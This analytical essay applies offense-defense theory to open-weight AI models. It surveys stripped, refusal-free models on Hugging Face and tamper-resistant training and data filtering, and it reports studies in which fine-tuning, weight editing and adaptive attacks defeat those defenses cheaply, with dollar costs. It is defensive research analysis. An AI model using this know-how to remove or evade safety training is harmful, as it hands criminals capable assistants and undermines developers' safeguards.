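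One successful attack can be final. Unlike captured territory, which takes soldiers and supplies to hold, a model stripped of its safeguards takes only disk space to keep. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, or about $4 worth of disk at $30 per terabyte. The developer also has nothing to win back, because the attacker has only a modified copy and the developer still has the original.

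That depends on the attacker's goal, however. An attacker who wants one working copy for private use can keep it indefinitely. But to get thousands of strangers to find and run it, the attacker needs other companies' websites and sometimes their computers, where defenders have some influence.

### Why a corrected model isn't like a software patch

| Step | Software patch | Corrected open-weight model |
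|---|---|---|
| The developer makes a fix | Often takes weeks | Can take minutes of computing |
| The fix goes out | Many computers install it automatically | Users have to download new weights |
| The user decides whether to install it | Installing it protects the user | Installing it protects other people from a misuser |
| A user ignores it | Intruders can attack that user | That user keeps a model that answers harmful requests |
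| Almost everyone installs it | Attackers have few targets left | One leftover copy can supply everyone else |

The user's motive makes the biggest difference, because someone who downloaded a model to misuse it would only lose by installing a correction.

Even people with a good reason to update are often slow to do so. Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a year-long survey of Ollama installations exposed to the internet, found that a version from 2024 was still among the most common from October 2025 onward, though it predates the fix for a well-known security flaw. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that after Keras, a machine-learning library, received critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

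Honest users may also have good reasons to keep using an old version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that people kept sending requests to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models after V3.1 and V3.2 came out. A plausible explanation is that companies had already tested their applications with the older models and didn't want to repeat the work. A corrected model would therefore not reach some users who have no objection to the correction.

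When a malicious model harms the person who downloads it, a warning works much like a patch, because anyone who hears it will want to delete the file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public models on the site found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times before the site disabled them. One copy was still available from Ollama's own collection of models when the article appeared.

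Users of a closed model don't control any of this. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled six older models, including GPT-4, to shut down on the same day in October 2026. After a shutdown, every request to the model fails, and customers have no copy to use instead.

### One remaining copy is enough

Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy of a model, and that each of them replaces it with a corrected version with probability 0.99. The chance that no old copy remains is:

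0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of replacing it with the repaired version. The chance that all of them switch is about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten old copies would remain. Each person would need about a 99.93 percent chance of switching for there to be even a 50 percent chance of replacing every copy. One remaining copy is enough for the attackers, because its owner can duplicate it for anyone who asks.

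The calculation assumes that the 1,000 decisions are independent, meaning that one person's choice neither affects nor predicts another's. That isn't true of copies that share a website. If the 1,000 copies were on ten sites, and each site deleted all of its copies with probability 0.99, the chance of removing every copy would be 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. So defenders might be able to clear a model from the public internet if only a few sites carry it, but they would still miss the copies on private disks.

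For those misusers, 0.99 is far too high. A misuser who will never switch has a probability of 0, so one such person makes the whole product 0.

This calculation doesn't include the price of realignment. Making the repair free would help here only if it persuaded more people to install it, contrary to what the ratio of costs would predict, and misusers would refuse it at any price. No amount of spending lets a defender recover every copy, so the offense-defense balance for that goal is effectively zero, even though repairing a single copy costs very little.

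### How many stripped models there are

Most public copies of stripped models are on Hugging Face. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing the risks of these models, Casper said that searching the site for two common labels brings up about 7,000 models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, puts the number at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

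Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a longer list of search terms and found 8,608 stripped models by September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads in total. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The download count can also exceed the number of people who have a stripped model, since one person can download the same file many times.

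10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged versions of them published between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the repackaged versions were compressed to run on ordinary computers. These numbers are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and didn't have people check its work.

Before November 2025, people published about 89 original stripped models a month. Then someone released a tool that automates the stripping, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338.

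### What happens when a host removes a model

At least 1,055 accounts have published original stripped models, and most of them published only one, so removing any one account would make little difference. By contrast, three accounts are responsible for 52 percent of the repackaged versions. 10a Labs therefore thinks that acting against a few repackagers would reduce availability more than acting against the people who strip the models.

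One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackaged models, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. Most of the originals also came from other people's accounts, so anyone could repackage them again.

Hugging Face removes some models itself. In early October 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its refusals, whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same creator, along with models that other people advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals may have other uses, so the company has to judge what each one is for. Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to do this reliably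 across so many models.

A much larger removal took place in 2025, though it involved models that generate images. Under pressure from payment companies, the sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to depict real people, mostly women. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organized to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They gave the files names like "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them.

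About a tenth of the deleted models were soon public again, and many of the others are probably on private disks. But the removal did make the models harder to find, because someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would no longer have found them.

### Companies that run models for others

Some people use stripped models through a company that runs them, and the company can cut off their access. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes one such firm, Abliteration AI, which made its own stripped version of GLM-5.3 and sells access to it but doesn't offer the weights for download. If the firm closed or a court stopped it, all of its customers would lose that version at once, as they would with a closed model. They could still look for someone else's stripped GLM-5.3.

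Venice.ai also sells access to models stripped of their safeguards, but its work would be harder to undo. According to 10a Labs, the company paid a well-known developer to make one such model, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it. Shutting down Venice.ai's service wouldn't affect those versions.

Most providers seem to avoid stripped models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models run by many companies.

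Providers matter most for the largest models, which cost so much to run that many people would have to use them through a provider. But 41 percent of the models that 10a Labs counted are versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a good laptop, where no provider can cut off access.

### Licenses and newer models

A developer can publish weights under a license that forbids harmful uses and sue violators. This might work against an identifiable company with paying customers, but the developer would first have to show that the company's model was derived from the licensed weights. Casper and colleagues mention statistical tests that could help by determining whether two models were trained independently. But before suing an anonymous person who runs a model at home, the developer would have to find out who that person is.

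Developers can also draw people away from an old model by publishing a better one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and noted that a more capable or efficient version of a model usually appears well within a year. Many downloads of older models come from automated software that never uses them. A 2023 model with its safeguards stripped out still works, but fewer people will want it over time.

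Stripped versions of new models appear soon after the originals. Sokhansanj found that the number of stripped models tended to jump after major releases, and 10a Labs found one account that covered 72 model families in 79 days. Someone who gives up an old stripped model will therefore probably replace it with a newer, more capable one. A new release reduces misuse only if its safety training is harder to remove.

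### Whether friction is worth the trouble

Defenders can make stripped models harder to find and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by hosts as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. There is also some evidence that convenience matters a great deal. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

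The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tool increased the supply of stripped models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, which can download and start a model with one command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of stripped models, which Ollama offers by default. If people mostly use whatever is easiest to install, removing a model from the most convenient places should reduce its use, even if copies remain elsewhere. But this evidence rests on timing, and other changes in 2025 could also have contributed to the growth.

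None of this would stop a determined person, who can download a copy from a less convenient site, get one from a friend, or remove the safeguards from the original for a few dollars. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that serious criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he considers that different from offering the result to everyone. He thinks Hugging Face may need to reconsider what it hosts.

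Woodward's position seems right. Removal takes little effort, and it probably reduces the number of people who misuse models on impulse or without much skill. It does much less to stop a small group willing to spend a week on the problem. The value of removal therefore depends on which group would do more harm, and casual users become a bigger concern as models can do more of the work for them.

### Who benefits from realignment

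Realignment works well for a company that checks other people's models before using them. The company is in the same position as someone installing a software patch, because it controls the copy, would suffer if the model behaved badly in front of customers, and can make the repair at little cost. It also has good reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies inherit the flaws of the open-weight models they build on, and Casper and colleagues point out that these models may have passed through several parties in different countries, any of which could have altered them.

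A company that had downloaded one of the models with a hidden trojan could fully restore the model's refusals and still have the trojan, so it would also need to scan the file.

The concentration that helps stripped models spread could also spread repairs. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of organizations that compress and repackage other developers' models. One of them, the community account of the program LM Studio, received 16.4 percent of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. If an organization like that checked each model and repaired those that needed it, everyone who downloaded them from it afterward would get a safer version without doing anything extra.

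## Whether models can be hardened before release

Realignment can't reach an attacker's copy of a model, but that alone doesn't show that attackers have the advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann define their ratio on the assumption that both sides use their resources as well as they can, and repairing a model after release may be a poor use of the defender's. Hardening the model before release is a better candidate for the best defense because every copy includes it, even the attacker's.

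The two main kinds of hardening are tamper-resistant training, which leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights but is meant to make it hard to extract, and data filtering, which keeps that knowledge out of the training data.

### Tamper-resistant training

An influential early method was TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training on ordinary text at the same time is supposed to keep the model useful. In simplified form, the method tries to minimize:

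loss = errors on ordinary tasks + λ × average harmfulness after simulated attacks

The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance. The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. Those attacks must also be short, because the developer runs many of them during training.

Later tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues both found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Qi and colleagues' paper on the durability of safeguards helped start the outside testing of such defenses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who cite both teams' tests in *Deep Ignorance*, say they left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate.

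Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field. Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams do the testing, even the best defenses last only several hundred training steps. (One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put many models and defenses through the same tests. They tampered with 21 open-weight models using nine methods with 40 variations each, or 360 attempts per model. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing answers. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test.

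For every model, at least one attack worked well, and the highest harmfulness score was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. Only two of those, one hardened with TAR and the other with CRL, showed even a partial improvement. CRL trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests differently.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmfulness after the most effective attack | Score on the general test before any attack |
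|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 0.88 | about 45% |
| Hardened with CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| Hardened with TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR reduced harmfulness the most, but it also cut the model's general score by 27 points, more than half. About 8 of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. CRL was more useful against accidental loss of safety. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unhardened model.

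Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, to three models. TAR again helped slightly on one Llama model, where it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD hardly changed the results. CTRL and T-Vaccine had the worst side effects, cutting the Llama models' general scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, about the level of random guessing. Even so, average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.

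These seven defenses ran with their inventors' recommended settings, which may not be the best. The team searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR by testing them against a deliberately weak attack. This helped considerably in some cases. With the new settings, Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and most of the tuned defenses also did less damage to general ability. But after a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with both the old and new settings.

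Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage therefore depends on how much effort the attacker makes, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A tuned defense can stop someone who trains briefly on mostly harmless data but do almost nothing against someone who trains a little harder. Training harder costs very little, so few attackers would have reason to stop at the weaker attempt.

### Attackers who adapt

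Attackers can also improve their methods. An adaptive attacker knows which defense the developer used and chooses an attack accordingly.

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt to a defense is to keep training the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys 15 defenses and finds that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains only briefly. It tests six of the defenses on four models against three versions of the same attack, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than at release, with an average increase of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

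The hardening made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 under the strongest version of the attack. The six hardened models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the model without hardening ended at 0.528.

But "more harmful than at release" is a low bar for the attacker, and the smallest increase was only 0.02. The VAA defense kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 in every run, although hardening had already reduced Zephyr's score on general tests from 66 to 43 percent. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.24 despite VAA, but the attack also cut the model's general test score from 46 to 26 percent, close to what guessing would give, so an attacker who wanted a capable assistant would have failed in that run.

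Some of the defenses try to link harmful and ordinary abilities so that an attack on the safety training ruins the whole model. This would be a success for the defender if it worked reliably, but it often didn't. With a defense called CTRAP, the attack on Zephyr raised harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 but lowered the model's general ability by only 7 points.

Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their longest attack was also limited, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold up against a longer one. They ran each combination only once and used a single set of attack examples, so the defenses could have done better or worse against a different attack.

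An attacker may not need to fine-tune. Many defenses protect against further training but leave models open to other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed this with two well-known methods that need few resources, one of which was editing the weights directly. On three tests, these methods raised the success rate of attacks on hardened models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Kuo, Smith and Yadav then designed an additional defense against them, which lowered success rates by 10 to 20 percent. Even if that means 20 percentage points, a success rate of 96 percent would fall only to 76 percent.

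Some hardened models held up far better than others, with results ranging from 16 to 96 percent. But attackers can choose among published models, so the least resistant model with the abilities they need matters more to them than the average.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Every defense described so far is meant to guard knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent a model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on data without documents related to biological threats. About 92 percent of the documents passed a keyword search, and in one version of the filter, a small language model checked some of the rest. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

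The filtered models performed much worse than the others on the dangerous topics and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the tamper-resistant methods in the same study could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those methods but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

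Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about biological threats, the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics, made the models less able to use the passage. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

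O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may not add much. This is a fair reply for simple questions but less convincing for long projects, which require knowing what to look for and how to combine many sources. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a web browser would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

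The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to mislead the model as well as keep it ignorant. This didn't clearly improve on filtering and sometimes raised the model's scores on questions about dangerous topics. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

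Training data can be filtered more precisely than by removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words and parts of words), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

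The factor of 7,000 compares two ways of training a model from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much training an attacker needs to undo the filtering. The attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned language and much of biology, and only has to add the missing part.

### Filtering that works but doesn't last

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much it takes to add what filtering left out of a model. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which includes several researchers from AISI, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

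The filtering was selective. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered models improved 99 percent as much on other proteins but only 36 percent as much on viral ones.

Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. Converted to money with the team's assumption of $4 per chip-hour, recovering the ability to predict viral sequences cost:

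| Size of model | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million weights | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million weights | about $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 |

AISI describes the filtering as effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning." Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, another study of biological models, also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

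Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. One run of about 300 million tokens takes around ten hours on a high-end chip, which costs $50 at $5 an hour, and they estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. The two studies don't really conflict, because resisting 300 million tokens of training is a large improvement over earlier defenses even though that much training is cheap.

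Neither price includes the cost of finding and preparing the data. For protein models this hardly matters, because most of the relevant data is public. For other subjects it could be the main expense. Paying an expert $100 an hour to collect and check suitable text for a month would cost about $16,000, 160 times the upper estimate for computing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

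How well filtering works also depends on the type of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that it works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little about a model's willingness to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, because those don't depend on a separate body of facts. Hacking is even harder to filter out, since people defending computer systems need much the same knowledge as attackers. Results also vary within biology, where one form of filtering proved ineffective in gpt-oss.

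A newer method might reduce how much useful knowledge honest users lose to filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store specialized knowledge, such as virology or computer security, in separate modules. A developer could publish the model without a module and offer the complete version to trusted scientists through a controlled service. One training run produced five combinations of abilities, so it cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

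With a module removed, the model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model did. But Roland and colleagues tested this with about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability.

### Multiplying the attacker's cost

If no safeguard is permanent, a developer can still try to make breaking it expensive. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) defines a "locked" model in these terms. The cost of an attack is the lowest cost of reaching a chosen level of performance by any strategy available to the attacker. A lock has to multiply that cost:

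factor = lowest cost of attacking the locked model / lowest cost of attacking the original

This definition assumes that the attacker, at least, will choose the best available attack. A defense that makes one kind of attack take a thousand times more resources has a factor of 1 if another kind takes no more than before. The definition sets no limit on the developer's resources, because the developer builds the defense once and it protects every copy. But attackers don't each have to repeat the work either, since they can share the result of one successful attack.

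Spectral deformation is an attempt to achieve a large factor. Training reduces a model's errors in small steps, like someone walking down into a valley in the dark. If the valley is very steep in one direction, the steps have to be short to avoid overshooting, and progress along the gentler directions becomes slow. For the simplest kind of training on a simple bowl-shaped valley:

steps needed ≈ constant × (steepest curvature / gentlest curvature)

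If a developer makes the steepest direction 100 times steeper without changing the gentlest one, training takes about 100 times as many steps. Spectral deformation changes the weights to create this steepness while leaving the model's answers the same.

If the attacker trains the model in the usual way, the developer can in principle make the factor as large as they like. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently get around any defense that works only by slowing training. Training then takes roughly as long as it did originally, so the factor falls to about 1. The paper's experiments are small, and the one on an 8-billion-weight Llama model covered a single layer, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

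Data filtering has produced more durable factors:

| Hardening | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents (Rathi and Radford) | Training a model to forget | 1.5 |
| Preventing the model from learning from individual tokens, but leaving them in the text (Rathi and Radford) | Training a model to forget | 3 |
| Replacing individual tokens with a blank (Rathi and Radford) | Training a model to forget | 13 |
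| Removing documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | Tamper-resistant training | more than 10 |
| Spectral deformation, against an adaptive attacker | No hardening | about 1 |

The factors for filtering measure how much more training an attacker needs to overcome filtering than to overcome other defenses, so the factor relative to a model with no defense could be larger.

To calculate the offense-defense balance, the developer's costs have to come in as well. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At the $3 an hour used earlier, that is $8,640. With $100 as the cost of the attack:

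100 / 8,640 = 0.012

This strongly favors offense but exaggerates the developer's disadvantage. The keyword search could have run on cheaper computers, and the developer can reuse the filtered data for other models.

The attacker's prospects are more informative. If the defender's resources are simply what it spent on hardening, that amount cancels out of Glaser and Kaufmann's formula:

attacker's prospects = attacker's resources / cost of the attack

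At $100 per attack, someone with $50 has prospects of 0.5 and will probably fail, while a group with $10,000 has prospects of 100. To reduce that group's prospects to 1, developers would need to make the attack 100 times as expensive. For the million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, they would need to make it 10,000 times as expensive. The calculation depends only on how much the developer's spending raised the cost of the attack, whether that spending was $8,640 or $8 million.

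### A settled balance or an immature defense

One argument that the balance is settled is that the developer has to choose a defense first. Once a model is public, research on attacks can make it easier to break, but research on defenses can't make it harder. A factor of 13 measured today is therefore an upper limit on how much that model's hardening will help in five years. The theorem on slowing training also rules out an entire class of defenses, and Casper and colleagues suspect there may be similar limits to removing knowledge from a finished model.

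However, researchers have had little time to develop these defenses. Casper and colleagues point out that most methods train a model against only a narrow class of attacks, and that nobody had thoroughly compared all the main kinds. They suggest simulating a wider variety of attacks, or starting tamper-resistant training during pretraining instead of adding it at the end. Hossain and colleagues improved some defenses by using better settings, which is evidence that some had not been working as well as they could, although those gains disappeared against a strong attack.

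Larger models might also be easier to defend. In the protein study, a model about 4.6 times as large cost roughly three to six times as much to restore. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost $4,700 to $7,900. That would deter many casual users but not an organized group. Rathi and Radford's results are less clear, because their larger filtered models needed less retraining relative to the computing used to train them. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so these conclusions about larger models are guesses.

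The evidence that hardening fails is strongest for refusals. Many teams have built defenses to protect them, and independent testers have broken nearly all of these. Changing this would take a new kind of defense. Whether hardening can work by filtering knowledge out of the training data is still an open question. Filtering has already raised the attacker's cost by a factor of ten or more, and the cost of collecting the right data to restore the knowledge is mostly unmeasured.

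This uncertainty is a problem for the theory as well as for developers. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance in terms of the best possible attack and defense, but researchers can only test the best found so far. When a new attack appears, the theory's supporters can say that the true balance always favored offense and the earlier measurement was wrong. The prediction is therefore hard to refute unless they commit to a measured balance and the outcome it implies before the attack.

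## Whether attack and defense can be told apart

Besides the relative cost of attack and defense, the theory considers distinguishability, or whether the two can be told apart. Jervis thought this could do even more to ease the security dilemma. If people could tell attack from defense in published models, a model host or a government could act against those who remove safeguards to cause harm and leave everyone else alone.

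### What an observer could inspect

An observer could look at the method someone used, the training data, the finished model or the stated purpose.

The fine-tuning method is little help in telling attack from defense. LoRA uses the same arithmetic whether a hospital is teaching a model to write medical notes, an attacker is removing its refusals or a company is restoring them. Rui Zhang and colleagues used the same six fine-tuning methods for attack and for repair. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals is easier to recognize because it has no other purpose, but it still doesn't show what the person wants the model for.

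Training data don't reliably distinguish attacks from repairs. Attack examples can contain harmful answers, but so can repair examples, because DPO shows the model a harmful answer alongside a safe one. Rui Zhang and colleagues got their best repair from the attacker's examples, after swapping which answer the training favored. Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, as Guo and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary examples. And few observers see the data. A company that sells fine-tuning, like the one whose service Qi and colleagues used, can inspect what its customers upload, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home doesn't have to show the examples to anyone.

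Testing a fine-tuned model shows whether it still refuses harmful requests, but not whether someone removed its refusals on purpose. Suppose a host tests 100,000 fine-tuned models. People deliberately stripped the refusals from 1,000 of them, and 5 percent of the rest lost theirs by accident. The test would flag the 1,000 stripped models and 4,950 others, so only about one flagged model in six would have been stripped on purpose. A host that cares only about what a model will answer could treat all the flagged models alike, but one looking for attackers would mostly find companies that had weakened their models by accident.

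The host also has to know which models to test. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes how hard it is to pick these models out of the vast number on sites like Hugging Face. The study found them by tracing how models were derived from one another, for example through fine-tuning, merging or compression. This method works only for public models, so it would miss a copy on a private disk.

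The remaining way to tell attack from defense is by stated purpose. A French foreign minister argued between the world wars that the only way to tell whether arms were defensive was to look into the owner's intentions. Hugging Face's rule against models designed for attack requires much the same inquiry. The model it removed in October 2026 had "offensive cyber" in its name, according to Stokel-Walker. The stripped GLM-5.3 that it left up, from the same creator, has a plainer name and asks users to accept conditions before they download it. If the name was the reason for the different treatment, the rule mostly catches people who are open about their purpose, and anyone can get around it by choosing a different name.

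Even a candid description can leave a model's purpose unclear. The creators of another stripped GLM-5.3 call it "built for offensive cybersecurity" and say that in tests it produced working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. This could describe a tool for criminals or for security testers, because "offensive security" is also the usual name for the work of people whom companies hire to attack their systems.

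### Security testers

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems before criminals do. An ordinary model may refuse to help, because a tester's request for a working attack can look exactly like a criminal's. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms value models with their refusals removed for staging realistic attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter suggests that police could also use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

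Jervis described a similar problem with submarines. A country that relies on missile submarines to deter an attack doesn't need to hunt its rival's submarines, but it may research how to do so because otherwise it can't be confident that its own are safe. Its rival can't easily tell this research from preparation for an attack. Research on refusals is just as ambiguous. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. The finding showed developers how fragile refusals are and helped other people remove them.

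The British foreign secretary Sir John Simon told interwar diplomats that attack and defense could each have clear cases even without a fine line between them. There are clear cases here too. Filtering dangerous material out of training data and realigning one's own copy of a model can't be attacks. Models stripped of their safeguards are harder to classify.

Jervis's discussion of tanks suggests one way to do it, which is to ask whether a country would still need a weapon if its rival didn't have it. France needed tanks in 1940 only because Germany had them, whereas Germany needed them to break through the French lines even if France had none. Tanks were therefore more useful for attack. By this standard, stripped models are mixed. Testers who imitate criminals need them mainly because criminals have them. But the staff at Hugging Face needed a model that would analyze their attack logs,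 and they would have needed one whatever tools the intruder had used. (The open-weight model they chose still had its safety training, so a defender who meets a refusal doesn't always need a stripped model.)

It is much easier to tell whether someone has published a stripped model than why they made it. A tester who keeps the model private can protect a client without giving attackers anything, and OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private. Publishing it would help anyone who downloads it, including attackers and testers who can't make their own.

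### The dispute over publishing stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for stripping safeguards from models, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. In Michigan Public's article, he compares AI to a search engine, which people can also use for many purposes, and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He warns that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models will "lock in power structure forever."

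Weidmann is right that removing a model's safeguards doesn't teach it anything. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models had more dangerous knowledge for an attack to uncover, so the same attack produces a more dangerous model when it starts from a more capable one.

His argument about power is stronger. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A small security firm outside the program could benefit from any resulting fixes but couldn't use the model on its own clients' systems. Removing stripped models from public sites would have a similar effect, because large organizations could make their own while small firms with less skill would have to do without.

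Cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who thinks Hugging Face may need to reconsider what it hosts, spoke of "a natural magnet for the bad guys." Michigan Public describes an exchange on a crime forum in which one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended Weidmann's tool. The exchange shows that criminals and testers can use the same software, though one conversation doesn't show how common this is.

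Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether these models belong on the site. That seems reasonable, because Weidmann and Woodward could both be right. Public stripped models give both small defenders and criminals something that large companies might otherwise keep to themselves.

Everyone gets the same file, so the most practical way to separate testers from criminals is to check who is using it. A company that runs a model for others can do this. Abliteration AI, which sells access to its own stripped GLM-5.3, lets customers add their own safeguards but hasn't introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media.

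Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to put guns only at the back of merchant ships, so that they couldn't start a fight. Jervis points out that most weapons can't be limited to defense in this way. A hosted model with strict checks on its customers would come fairly close to a defense-only weapon, though a customer could still lie or misuse the model after passing the checks. Published weights can't be limited this way, because anyone who downloads them can remove the restriction.

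### Which parties the theory fits

The security dilemma arises when each party wants only to be safe but its precautions endanger the others. The table places four pairs in Jervis's four situations.

| Parties | Do their precautions endanger each other? | Situation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal misuser and a developer | No | Offense has the advantage and defensive measures are recognizable: no dilemma, but aggression can succeed | High that there is no dilemma, moderate about the advantage |
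| A company and the stranger whose altered model it downloads | No | Defense has the advantage and is recognizable: doubly stable | Moderate |
| Security testers and the public | Yes, to some extent | Defense has the advantage, but nobody can tell the tools apart: a milder dilemma | Low |
| States or laboratories that publish competing models | Unclear | The same milder dilemma, if there is one | Very low |

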